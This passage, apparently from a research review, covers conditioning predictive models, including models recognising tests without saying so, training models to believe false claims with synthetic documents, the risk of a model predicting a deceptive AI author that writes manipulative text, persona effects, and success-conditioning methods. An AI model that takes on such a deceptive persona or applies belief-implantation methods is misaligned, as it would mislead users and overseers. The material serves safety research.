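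Models can also overlook cruder signs. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of robot-control tests, models rarely remarked that the camera images were visibly artificial. In hazardous tasks where their reasoning was visible, models suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of longer ones in which they controlled the robot step by step. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it did not. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the episodes that aroused suspicion may have been more obviously dangerous.

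A model may be able to recognise an artificial prompt without mentioning it, so its silence doesn't prove that it has accepted the scenario. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models, when asked, could tell test transcripts from real use well above chance.

Testers' attempts to make their scenarios more convincing give some evidence of how much added realism can help a condition. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes a model's suspicion of being tested that is caused by a poor simulation from suspicion caused by the task itself. It describes earlier work in which a new model continued the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. The model then suspected a test about as often as it did in ordinary use. But this method needs a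 real conversation to start from, and no such record exists for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

If the task itself makes a model suspicious, that suspicion may be impossible to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows how people use it could therefore reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the files and tools look. A request to continue the first correct solution to a famous problem has the same weakness, because the improbable part is what the user wants.

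### Teaching a model an implausible fact

Hubinger and colleagues suggested building the condition into the training data by removing whatever makes it look implausible. They warned that the model might then learn to predict the filtering. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a related method that adds false documents instead of removing true ones. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, ranging from invented recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity.

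For each claim, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, were set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers compared this with prompting, using the best of 20 persuasive prompts written by Claude. Both methods led the model to use most of the claims in related tasks. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F would use the wrong temperature when writing code for an oven.

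When Slocum and colleagues told the model to rely on common sense and first principles, the effect of the prompt fell sharply, but the trained beliefs mostly survived, as they did through four turns of argument with another model. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim was generally a good predictor of how well training would work.

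Prior plausibility therefore matters for training as well as for prompts, but explanations of a document don't affect the two in the same way. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. That notice fully explains the document, so a careful reader would learn nothing about the world from the rest. The model recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Training on them still implanted the plausible claims almost as well as it did without the notices, which weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. Training failed for all the claims only when the examples were conversations in which the model had been told to pretend the claim was true.

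Developers might use this method to make a condition seem ordinary to a model that would otherwise attribute it to fiction, error or a hoax. However, the synthetic documents contained the false facts they taught. Documents from a world in which someone has solved the alignment problem could teach a model that a solution exists, but someone would have to write the solution into them for the model to learn it.

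## AI authors as an explanation, and what happens to the safety guarantee

An improbably good text might also come from an AI system. Hubinger and colleagues call this possibility a major challenge, unlike the possibility that the text is fiction. They give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. A game that strong was most likely played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by a machine in 2022, because chess programs had become far better than any person.

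Suppose, for illustration, that machines play 1 per cent of all recorded games and that one human game in 100,000 is exceptionally strong. If only one machine game in a million is that strong, learning that a game is exceptionally strong lowers the odds that a machine played it from 1:99 to 1:990. If half of machine games are that strong, the same information raises the odds to about 500:1. Machines play the same share of games in both cases, so the difference between the results comes entirely from their skill.

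Hubinger and colleagues expected AI systems to write a growing share of all text and to get better at writing it. They gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article that ended by saying "an AI writer" had written it. When they asked for the author right after the heading, with no article in between, the model answered "Sophia". In the first case, the model may have taken the style of its own article as a sign of an AI author. But OpenAI had fine-tuned this model, which could have made it more likely to mention AI, and Sophia is also the name of a well-known talking robot.

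### How much text AI systems write

AI-written text has become common since then. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the programs' errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

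Little of this text resembles what someone asking for excellent work wants. The share with AI involvement was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of hair salons and dog walkers, and 11.6 per cent on the few hundred most connected, such as those of Harvard and the European Union. The odds of AI involvement are therefore about a third as high on the most prominent sites, so naming one of them in a prompt should, for now, make a human author more likely.

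A human byline has become weaker evidence that a person wrote the text. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) searched Bing for 2,000 titles of how-to articles and found that AI had written most of the text on about 10 per cent of the sites it could analyse. Many of these sites were generic blogs full of advertisements, with made-up authors.

A prompt naming an expert usually calls for scholarly writing, and AI has a part in that too. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists earlier estimates, including 7 to 15 per cent of peer reviews at computing conferences in 2023–24. In a survey from early 2024, 9 per cent of researchers said they often used AI to draft, summarise or restyle text. However, these estimates concern the wording, while the argument about dangerous authors depends on who had the ideas, and a researcher who has a chatbot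 polish an abstract is still the source of the ideas in it.

Some evidence suggests that models treat quality as a sign of who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 1,000 texts of about 500 words. The models named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7 per cent of cases, though these had written only 40 per cent of the texts. They were correct about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In their written reasoning, they often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and Gemini. Every possible author was an AI system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would attribute an excellent text to an AI rather than a person.

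### From a capable author to a deceptive one

An AI author may be harmless, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about a deceptive one, which hides aims its developers would reject. Suppose a user asks the model for a full solution to the alignment problem dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one so soon, but a powerful deceptive AI could publish something that looks like a solution and is written to manipulate its readers. If the model assigns this explanation a higher probability, its best prediction is the manipulative text, even though the model has no aims of its own.

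The training data doesn't have to contain any such AI. The model only has to assign some probability to one, and the request for an extraordinary result then raises that probability. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. It would be unwise to trust that person's advice, and hundreds of such people might pose a serious threat.

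The first part of this argument is the same inference as in the chess example, but the rest depends on assumptions. One is that a large enough share of the AI systems to which the model assigns some probability aim to deceive people who use predictive models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that some such systems are enough to create a danger, but if their share is tiny, few samples will imitate them.

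Another assumption is that a weaker model's imitation of a superintelligence would do serious harm. A model that can't solve the alignment problem may also be unable to work out how a superintelligence would manipulate readers, though cruder deception might still do serious harm. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such an output is always fatal, which is a worst case chosen for planning and has no experimental support. They considered accepting only computer-checkable proofs, but thought people could formally verify almost none of what they want from a powerful AI.

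They also conclude that a prediction about the future is probably safe if misaligned AI is unlikely to exist by the date in the prompt, and dangerous if it is likely to exist. The method would then work only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway, unless users can find conditions that make misaligned AI less likely.

### Whether a model has to simulate the world

Some readers doubted that language models could do anything like this. The reader who cited AlphaFold against Jermyn's textbook also argued that simulating even one history could require far more computation than a model can use for an answer. This reader expected a very capable model to behave like a forecaster who compares many partial theories and knows that none of them can reproduce the world.

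Jermyn answered that he was using "simulation" loosely, to mean that the model's predictions would look as if they came from a simulation. He imagined a model with detailed knowledge of how people think and some basic physical facts, such as that human bodies are fragile, but no representation of individual cells. He also thought that models capable of fairly sophisticated simulation could plausibly exist before advanced AI becomes a serious threat.

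Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor has to model some of the world beyond the author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. It would probably model the author's immediate surroundings in the most detail and distant events only roughly, because more detail about distant events would hardly improve its prediction of the next token.

This answer is enough to defend the inference about authors. The chess-playing model that Karvonen studied estimated its players' skill from their moves alone, and a language model could similarly come to expect an AI author without simulating how anyone built the AI. The answer defends the textbook less well, because something still has to do the work of two thousand years of research. So the objection gives more reason to doubt the benefits Jermyn hoped for than to doubt that a model could predict the wrong kind of author.

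### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of its base distribution, which is reassuring only if the base distribution is safe. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn asks for a distribution that one can sample many times without ever getting a bad output. Nobody knows how to write one down, so he suggests training a generative model on what people do, but a model trained on today's web also learns from AI authors.

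Jermyn saw two ways in which a more powerful system becomes less safe. First, selecting from many samples returns rarer outputs. The model might play a capable biologist on the best day of their life or a biologist better than any now alive, but it might also play a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Second, a prompt for an extremely capable person makes a riskier kind of author more probable in every sample, including the first, because a deceptive AI also fits the description.

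Conditioning has a similar bound, with P(C) in place of q, and the bound remains true when the author changes. But it permits a large increase in harm. Suppose one text in 100,000 in the base distribution is a harmful one written by a deceptive AI, and all the others are harmless. Someone who tests the model with 1,000 samples has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. If the model is then conditioned on something true of one text in 10,000, including all those by the deceptive AI, one sample in ten is harmful, and a user who draws ten has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one.

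A quantilizer with q of one in 10,000 could do equally badly, but only if its score ranked the deceptive texts near the top. In both cases, the guarantee depends on knowing how much harm the base distribution contains, and ordinary testing can't reveal harm this rare.

A reader of Jermyn's post raised a related problem, that the guarantee needs an upper limit on the hidden cost of an action. Jermyn agreed and doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's inequality itself needs only a finite average cost under the base distribution, but without an upper limit, nobody can estimate that average from samples. Suppose one output in a billion causes a disaster with a trillion times the cost of an ordinary mistake. Such disasters would add a thousand times as much to the average as an ordinary mistake in every output, yet a million samples would probably contain none.

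Another reader expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter much less than a training distribution that was unsafe from the start. The example supports this view, because the same condition would have done no harm if no deceptive AI had contributed to the base distribution.

### Making a human author more probable

Hubinger and colleagues looked for conditions that make AI authors unlikely. The simplest is a date in the near future, which leaves little time for anyone to build a powerful AI. But people also have little time to do the work, so asking for a breakthrough by next year can make an AI author more probable. Another option is to describe an event that would delay AI, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. In their most extreme example, a nuclear war sets civilisation back, but enough safety researchers survive to keep working for a long time without anyone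 building an advanced AI.

None of these events rules out an AI that already exists. If a malign superintelligence can fake any observation, it can fake news of a war too. Let s be the probability the model assigns to such a system existing now, and suppose the system would certainly make the world match the user's condition, C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is behind the text is s/P(C). To keep this at or below 1 per cent, P(C) must be at least 100 × s. If s is one in 10,000, P(C) must be at least 1 per cent, so the condition can make excellent work at most 100 times more probable. This would raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion result to at most one in ten million.

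This limit assumes that the AI knows in advance what the user will ask. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is less strict if the AI is less likely to match the condition. An AI that can't foresee a prompt's exact wording is about as unlikely as a person to produce it, so only the improbability of the condition's content counts toward the limit.

The limit also depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. A user might think nuclear war fairly likely, while the model, which predicts international politics better, assigns it a lower probability than a hidden superintelligence. Describing a war would then make matters worse.

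Training a model only on older text would lower s, because a hidden superintelligence was less likely in the past. But the model would have less training data and no knowledge of recent events. If developers keep the recent data and prompt the model with a different past, the prompt will contradict the training data. For example, the model might treat a prompt describing a nuclear war in 2020 as fiction or manipulation.

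Developers could instead remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn that AI systems exist but never wrote any of the text it has to predict. Any AI text that remains would be evidence against this, and detection programs are not accurate enough to catch it all. Visokay and colleagues could correct for the programs' errors when estimating a percentage, but this doesn't identify which pages the programs got wrong. Even perfect removal might fail, because a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants.

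A user could also accept an AI author and try to make a trustworthy one more likely, for example by describing a world in which every major developer uses a particular safe method. Hubinger and colleagues saw this mainly as a backstop, since the user would already need to know a good method and could use it to build a safe AI directly.

### Mild conditions

When a request is milder, it remains plausible that humans wrote the output. As in Jermyn's proposals for the Alignment Forum, a user could divide a problem into parts and ask for a few years of research on each. The user could first ask for research on how to condition models safely, since people are more likely to make progress on that than to solve the whole alignment problem.

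Drawing many samples can bring the risk back. If each sample has an independent one in 1,000 chance of imitating a deceptive AI, a user who draws 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one that does. The risk grows more slowly if the chances are correlated. For example, the model may already assign a probability near zero or one to deceptive systems existing, while the user is unsure. Then either all the samples are safe or all are dangerous, and drawing more makes little difference.

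A reader of Jermyn's post on quantilizers suggested raising the standard gradually. The user would keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist, while training the model on its own outputs so that its idea of fairly good biology improved. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden switch from human authors to AI ones, but he didn't find it very comforting, because a series of small steps could also lead from an average person to a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues also objected to schemes of this kind because training on AI outputs gives the model more reason to expect an AI author.

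### Asking for less

The most cautious response is to request only what the model can do, which Hubinger and colleagues call staying on the capability elicitation frontier. If a model can write a competent research paper but not a revolutionary one, prompting it for a revolutionary paper makes an AI author more likely without making the paper any better. By this standard, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" was far too much to request from GPT-3.5.

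To find the frontier, they suggest listing conditions from most to least probable, measuring the model's performance under each, and stopping when it no longer improves. The user notices the frontier only after going one step past it, so the steps should be small. The method works only for tasks where someone can measure performance. For questions with definite answers, today's assistants may reach the frontier without any special condition, since naming an expert hardly changes their accuracy.

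Asking for less gives up some of what conditioning was supposed to provide. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that careful conditions could extend the safe range from what an average person can do to the best that any group of people could conceivably do. No human could plausibly have written anything better than that, so they thought that conditioning on it would essentially guarantee an AI author. They concluded that developers would need other methods for more capable systems.

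### Which AI a model predicts

Companies now train their chatbots to answer as AI assistants, although Hubinger and colleagues warned that asking a predictive model to continue the words of an AI is highly unsafe. Much of such a chatbot's behavior depends on what kind of AI the model predicts the assistant to be.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects this expectation. They pretrained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, told each that it was an AI assistant, and gave it thousands of questions that offered a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Two versions were also trained on synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training data, which showed AI systems behaving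 well for one version and badly for the other. Some of the questions were based on articles and others on textbooks. The researchers wrote documents about situations like those in the article questions, but none for the textbook questions.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
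| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model trained on ordinary text was close to chance on the article questions. Adding stories of bad behaviour had little effect on those questions and none on the textbook questions. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger. Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training. With a prompt telling the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one with good examples. The version with bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which a simple theory of imitation wouldn't predict.

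The models were small and made one choice at a time, so the results are weak evidence of how a capable system would act over a long task. The results do suggest that developers can influence which AI a model predicts, and that adding good examples may work better than removing bad ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) extends the idea by adding demonstrations of the desired assistant to the pretraining of 3-billion-parameter models.

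*The persona selection model*, a 2026 essay by researchers at Anthropic, gives a general account of such results. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including real and fictional AI systems, and that each post-training example is evidence about which of them the assistant is. In one experiment it describes, researchers trained a model to answer like the good robot from the second *Terminator* film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil robot from that film. The date contained no request for harm, but it changed which character the model imitated. The researchers leave open how completely this account explains an assistant's behaviour.

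Hubinger later wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training purely for prediction had continued to produce predictors and not agents, even in much larger models. He lowered his estimate of the risk that this would fail from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. He wrote that the main problem of this kind in practice had been misaligned personas. These are a milder version of the deceptive author he had warned about, because imitating such a character cannot make a model more capable than it already is.

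## Conditioning on success or a high score

An author's name or a future date is only indirect evidence of how good a text will be. Developers can give a model more direct information by collecting attempts at a task, recording the result of each, and training the model to predict each action from the situation and the eventual result. They then enter a good result and let the model predict the actions. This is called success conditioning, and the model imitates the distribution of behaviour among the successful attempts. Training an ordinary imitator on only the successful attempts has the same aim.

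In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break bricks. The record of a human game is a series of screens, moves and points. A model trained on many such records plays like a typical person by default, but like a high-scoring person if the user asks for a high score.

Two groups proposed the idea in 2019. Jürgen Schmidhuber called his version upside-down reinforcement learning, because it takes the desired reward as an input and produces actions, whereas many earlier methods predict the reward from the actions. Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine called theirs reward-conditioned policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In 2021 the Decision Transformer applied the kind of network used in language models to whole records of play. Its users enter a target score at the start and lower it as the model earns points.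 The model turned out to produce optimal actions only under strict conditions, although the paper's abstract stated that it "simply outputs the optimal actions".

### The gain from one choice

The simplest case is a single choice followed by success or failure. Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the recorded attempts, and Q(a) the probability that it succeeds. The average success rate is V = Σ p(a)Q(a). By Bayes' rule,

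p(a | success) = p(a) Q(a) / V.

Conditioning on success therefore multiplies each action's probability by Q(a)/V, so that actions with better than average results become more common. If the model now chooses with these new probabilities, its success rate is

Σ p(a) Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q)/V.

Here Var(Q) is the variance of Q, the average squared difference between an action's success rate and V. The last step holds because the average of Q² equals V² + Var(Q).

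Suppose people choose a good action 10 per cent of the time and a poor one otherwise. The good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the poor one 10 per cent. Each action contributes 9 successes per 100 attempts, so the overall success rate, V, is 18 per cent. Conditioning on success raises the good action's probability from 10 to 50 per cent, which raises the success rate to 50 per cent. If the model makes new attempts with these probabilities, training it on the new successes raises the good action's probability to 90 per cent and the success rate to 82 per cent.

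If all actions are equally good, Var(Q) is zero and conditioning does not improve the success rate. When the output alone determines success, as with a proof that is either correct or not, every Q is 0 or 1, the variance is V(1 − V), and the formula gives a success rate of 100 per cent. In the earlier example, where one proof in 1,670 was excellent, exact conditioning on success would make every proof excellent.

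The formula gives the value of imitating the successes perfectly, but a trained model will fall far short of this. To begin a proof with the right probabilities, it would have to accurately estimate how likely each possible first sentence is to lead to a correct proof, which may be as hard as finding one. The formula also doesn't determine how many successes a model must be trained on before it can imitate them.

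### The optimization problem behind it

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, asks what success conditioning optimizes, since it never estimates the value of an action or searches for the best one. The answer is a trust-region problem, which means finding the largest improvement available without moving too far from the original policy. Success conditioning measures the distance between the new policy π and the old policy p by the chi-squared divergence,

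χ²(π‖p) = Σ p(a) [π(a)/p(a) − 1]².

This divergence grows quickly when a policy gives substantial probability to actions that used to be rare, but only a little when it drops a common action. Russo proves that the success-conditioned policy gives the greatest improvement within a certain limit on this divergence, averaged over the situations that arise in successful attempts. "Improvement" here is a first-order estimate, which ignores that a new policy will encounter different situations.

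The data determine the limit here, whereas in other trust-region methods the developer chooses it. The limit in each situation is Var(Q)/V², which Russo calls action-influence because it measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. With a single choice, action-influence also equals the relative improvement and the divergence. All three are 1.78 in the example above, where the success rate rose from 18 to 50 per cent, an increase of 178 per cent.

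Developers can use this equality before making any new attempts. They compute the divergence by running the old and new policies on the successful attempts they already have, and if it is close to zero, the new policy will hardly be better. Russo leaves open how reliable this check is for large models, which only approximate the ideal policy.

Russo also claims that when exact success conditioning fails, it does so by being too cautious. For example, suppose a player divides their time equally between two slot machines, one that pays out 49.5 per cent of the time and one that pays out 50.5 per cent. Conditioning on a win raises the player's success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Always using the better machine would raise it to 50.5 per cent, so conditioning closes only 1 per cent of the gap. With enough data, the player could compare the two averages and switch to the better machine. Repeated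 conditioning multiplies the odds of choosing that machine by only 1.02 each time, so the player would need about 230 rounds to choose it 99 per cent of the time.

The method is cautious only where the choice of action makes little difference compared with the average success rate. This is true of the slot machines, where action-influence is tiny. For the proofs, action-influence is about 1,670, and the same theorem allows a correspondingly large change in the model's behaviour.

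Success conditioning is guaranteed never to lower the success rate only when the conditioning is exact, and a trained model only approximates it. For text, Russo shows that the trained model's success rate differs from the ideal one by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's extra prediction error in nats, summed over the whole text. For an extra error of 0.02 nats, this bound is 10 percentage points. An extra error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a thousand tokens, which raises the bound to 71 points. The guarantee also covers only success as measured. In a single choice, conditioning can multiply any unmeasured harm by up to 1/V, the usual ceiling for a condition.

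### Selecting for luck

In the example with the good and the poor action, half of the recorded successes came from the poor action. Those people were lucky, and a model that imitates successful people imitates them too. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) use the same kind of example in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* to show how the method fails. Even with unlimited data, one round of conditioning gives a 50 per cent success rate when 90 per cent is achievable. Making the good action better doesn't necessarily help. Suppose it succeeded 99 per cent of the time but people chose it only 1 per cent of the time, and the poor action succeeded 1 per cent of the time. The success rate after conditioning would still be 50 per cent.

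The problem is worse when results vary in size, because an action that sometimes wins can lose much more at other times. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game with three actions, which the recorded players choose equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose on average. One of them pays 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5, so it must lose 6 the other half of the time.

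Suppose a user asks the model for a return of 1. Two-thirds of the recorded attempts with that return took the safe action and one-third won the gamble. The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17.

More data can't correct this, because the model is already imitating the record perfectly. The user asked for a return of exactly 1 and now gets it 83 per cent of the time instead of 50, but they probably wanted a good average. Asking for 1 would have achieved that only if nobody in the record had won 1 by gambling. If a bigger prize were available only through the other gamble, asking for it would make the model take that gamble every time.

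Paster and colleagues explain that the record of winners misrepresents how the game works, because the gamble never loses among attempts that returned 1. They prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a requested result only if knowing the result wouldn't change one's predictions of the game's chance events. Knowing the final score usually would change them, but knowing the average score of everyone who played the same way would not.

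ESPER sorts the attempts into groups and replaces each attempt's own score with the average score of its group. To form the groups, one part of the system is trained to predict the game's next state from an attempt's group, and another part adjusts the groups to make this prediction harder. The groups then contain information about how people played, but as little as possible about how lucky they were. The final model learns to act given the group's average score.

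Paster and colleagues tested this on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and on the number puzzle 2048. They also tested CQL, an established method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score is 1 in each game.

| Game | Conditioned on the score | CQL | Conditioned on the group average (ESPER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
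| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Plain conditioning still beat CQL at Connect Four, so the problem caused by luck doesn't always outweigh the method's advantages. The problem had attracted little attention because earlier tests had mostly used games and simulated robots with little or no randomness.

Whether luck matters when conditioning on success depends on how success is defined. A program can check a proof from its text alone, but the success of an investment plan depends on later events that its author doesn't control. A model asked for the plan of a fund that made a thousandfold return would probably produce a reckless one, because most funds with such returns presumably took large risks, and many others went bankrupt taking the same risks.

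#### How high to set the bar

Developers often turn scores into a yes-or-no condition by counting every attempt above some threshold as a success. Russo uses an example with a hundred slot machines to show how the choice of threshold can help or hurt. One machine nearly always pays close to its average of 0.9. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but mostly pay close to 0 or 1. The original policy picks a machine at random.

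With a threshold of 0.75, the best machine succeeds about 97 per cent of the time and a typical other machine about a third of the time, so conditioning on success makes the best machine more likely. With a threshold of 0.99, the best machine succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time and a typical other machine about 6 per cent, so conditioning makes the best machine less likely than it was at the start. A moderately high threshold separates the machines better than labels based on the average payment would, but a very high one favours machines with more variable payments.

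### When the method finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which asking for a high score produces one. The score must occur often enough in the recorded attempts, in at least a fraction α of them. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that at each step the chance of anything other than the expected consequence is at most ε. The target must also fall by exactly the points earned so far. If an attempt has H steps and each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the model's average score then falls short of the target by at most

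ε (1/α + 2) H².

With no randomness, ε is zero and the model achieves any target that the data contain, including the best possible score. Even a little randomness weakens this guarantee quickly as tasks get longer. If ε is 1 per cent and one attempt in ten reached the target, the shortfall in a one-step task is at most 0.12 points. In a ten-step task, the bound is 12 points, which exceeds the maximum score of 10, so it guarantees nothing. Requesting rarer scores also weakens the bound, because more of each score may be due to luck.

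Writing text is deterministic in this sense, because each token the model chooses is added to the text. The method therefore suits language when the text alone determines the result, and developers regularly use it there. In STaR, for example, a language model writes out its reasoning for many questions, and the developers train it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

The requirement that the data contain the target is harder to meet. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game with no randomness in which the first move leads to one of two places. In the better place, a rewarding move earns 1 point, but the recorded players made it only one time in ten. In the worse place, it earns half a point, and they made it half the time. A score of 5 therefore needs either five rewarding moves in the better place, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or ten in the worse place,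 which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A model asked for a score of 5 will infer that the player started with the worse move.

The model chooses the better place only when conditioned on a score too high to reach from the worse one. In a game of H steps, at most one recorded attempt in 10^(H/2) has such a score, or one in ten billion for a game of 20 steps. A method that evaluates each move separately can learn from far fewer games, because it needs only examples of each move, which can come from different games.

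The same weakness prevents success conditioning from reliably combining parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one attempt starts well and ends badly, another starts badly and ends well, and both pass through the same situation halfway. An ideal learner would join the good start to the good ending. But each attempt has only one overall result, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that conditioning on it can't stitch attempts together in general, even with unlimited data. They concluded that the method is unlikely to be a general solution but shows promise for deterministic tasks with good data.

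Success labels are of limited use for research on open problems. If the data contain no solution to a problem, no attempt at it is labeled a success, although different attempts may contain parts of the solution.

### Labels for single actions

Many of these difficulties come from labeling a long series of actions with a single result. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported a system that labels short stretches of action instead. The paper, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), describes a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot's arms.

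The company had found that robots trained only to imitate people often succeed about half the time but rarely become reliable. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation that its training data don't cover, where it makes a larger mistake. The failure may also come long after the mistake that caused it. For example, a robot that can't insert the coffee holder into an espresso machine may have gripped it at the wrong angle much earlier.

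To find such mistakes, Amin and colleagues train a second, smaller model on attempts that people have marked as successes or failures. It uses the camera images and the instruction to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, counting failure as a very long delay. Comparing its predictions at different times gives the advantage, which measures how much more or less progress the robot made than expected. Each action in the training data is labeled with the text "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot later performs a task, the input always contains the positive label.

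This is success conditioning, but here success means doing better than expected from the present situation. A good movement can get a positive label even if the attempt later fails. The predictions also average over many attempts, which removes some of the luck, though luck during the labelled stretch can still affect the result. The robot model learns from both good and bad actions because both stay in the data with their labels.

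The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people controlling many kinds of robots. Amin and colleagues then trained it for each task, let it practise, relabelled all the data and trained the model again. In some practice attempts, an expert could take over to correct a mistake, and the corrections always received the positive label.

| Task | Practice attempts in each of two rounds | Result after the second round |
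|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many boxes per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

Practice also more than doubled the number of espressos made per hour and the number of shirts folded in a test with more varied laundry. It roughly halved the failure rate on both tasks. The final success rate was over 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. However, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second, even though the success rate rose both times.

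Amin and colleagues trained two other versions on the same practice data for the T-shirts and shorts. One used advantage-weighted regression, which gives good actions more weight in training and largely ignores bad ones. It succeeded fairly often but worked much more slowly. The other used a form of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and also performed much worse than the version using labels. This comparison favours labels as a way to reuse old data. It is weaker evidence about how PPO would do with its own fresh attempts, which it is designed to learn from but which are hard to collect on real robots.

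The labels account for only part of the improvement, because the model already had them before it practised and the large gains came when it added its own experience. People still had to judge each attempt, put the objects back and sometimes take over. *Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, recommends that reports on such systems include the rate of human intervention and the number of safety incidents. It also points out that working in rounds lets developers test each new version independently before it collects more data.

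### Repeated rounds

Repeating the conditioning can overcome the luck problem when each round includes new attempts. In the single-choice case, k rounds multiply an action's original probability by Q(a)ᵏ, apart from a common factor. This is the same as keeping only people who chose the action and succeeded with it k times in a row. In the example with two actions, a third round brings the success rate to 89 per cent, close to the maximum of 90. Each round also needs fewer attempts than the last. Collecting a thousand successes takes about 5,600 attempts at the original success rate, 2,000 after one round and 1,200 after two.

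Repeated rounds might also take a model beyond human performance. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks was the reader who suggested to Jermyn in July 2022 that the standard could rise gradually in this way. He had just published *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. In Marks's scheme, a generative model first learns from human attempts with recorded scores. The user asks for a score in, say, the top 5 per cent of those seen so far, which makes the model a quantilizer. The model's own attempts then join the training data, and as the scores improve, the same request sets a higher standard.

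An ideal version would narrow the distribution quickly. Suppose each round replaces the old data completely and the model reproduces the top 5 per cent exactly. Outputs that remain in the top group become 20 times more probable in each round, so seven rounds can make them over a billion times more probable. With a thousand attempts per round, this seems to take 7,000 attempts instead of a billion.

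That saving depends on the scores and on how well the model generalises. The first thousand attempts will almost certainly not include the one-in-a-billion result. They can help only if partly successful attempts score higher than the rest and resemble the final result in a way the model can learn. This is plausible for a game with points, or for folding shirts faster, but not for a problem on which nearly every attempt scores zero.

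After seven rounds, the bound on hidden harm is as loose as for a single draw from the top billionth. Small steps give people more chances to notice a problem, but they don't tighten the bound.

Marks suggested limiting the drift by always taking a fixed proportion of the data, such as half, from the original human attempts. This has a limited effect if the user keeps asking for the top 5 per cent of the combined data. Once the model is much better than people, nearly all of that 5 per cent comes from the model's half, so it is roughly the top 10 per cent of the model's own attempts. Each round still narrows the distribution about tenfold, and with an ideal model the total narrowing passes a factor of a billion after nine rounds instead of seven.

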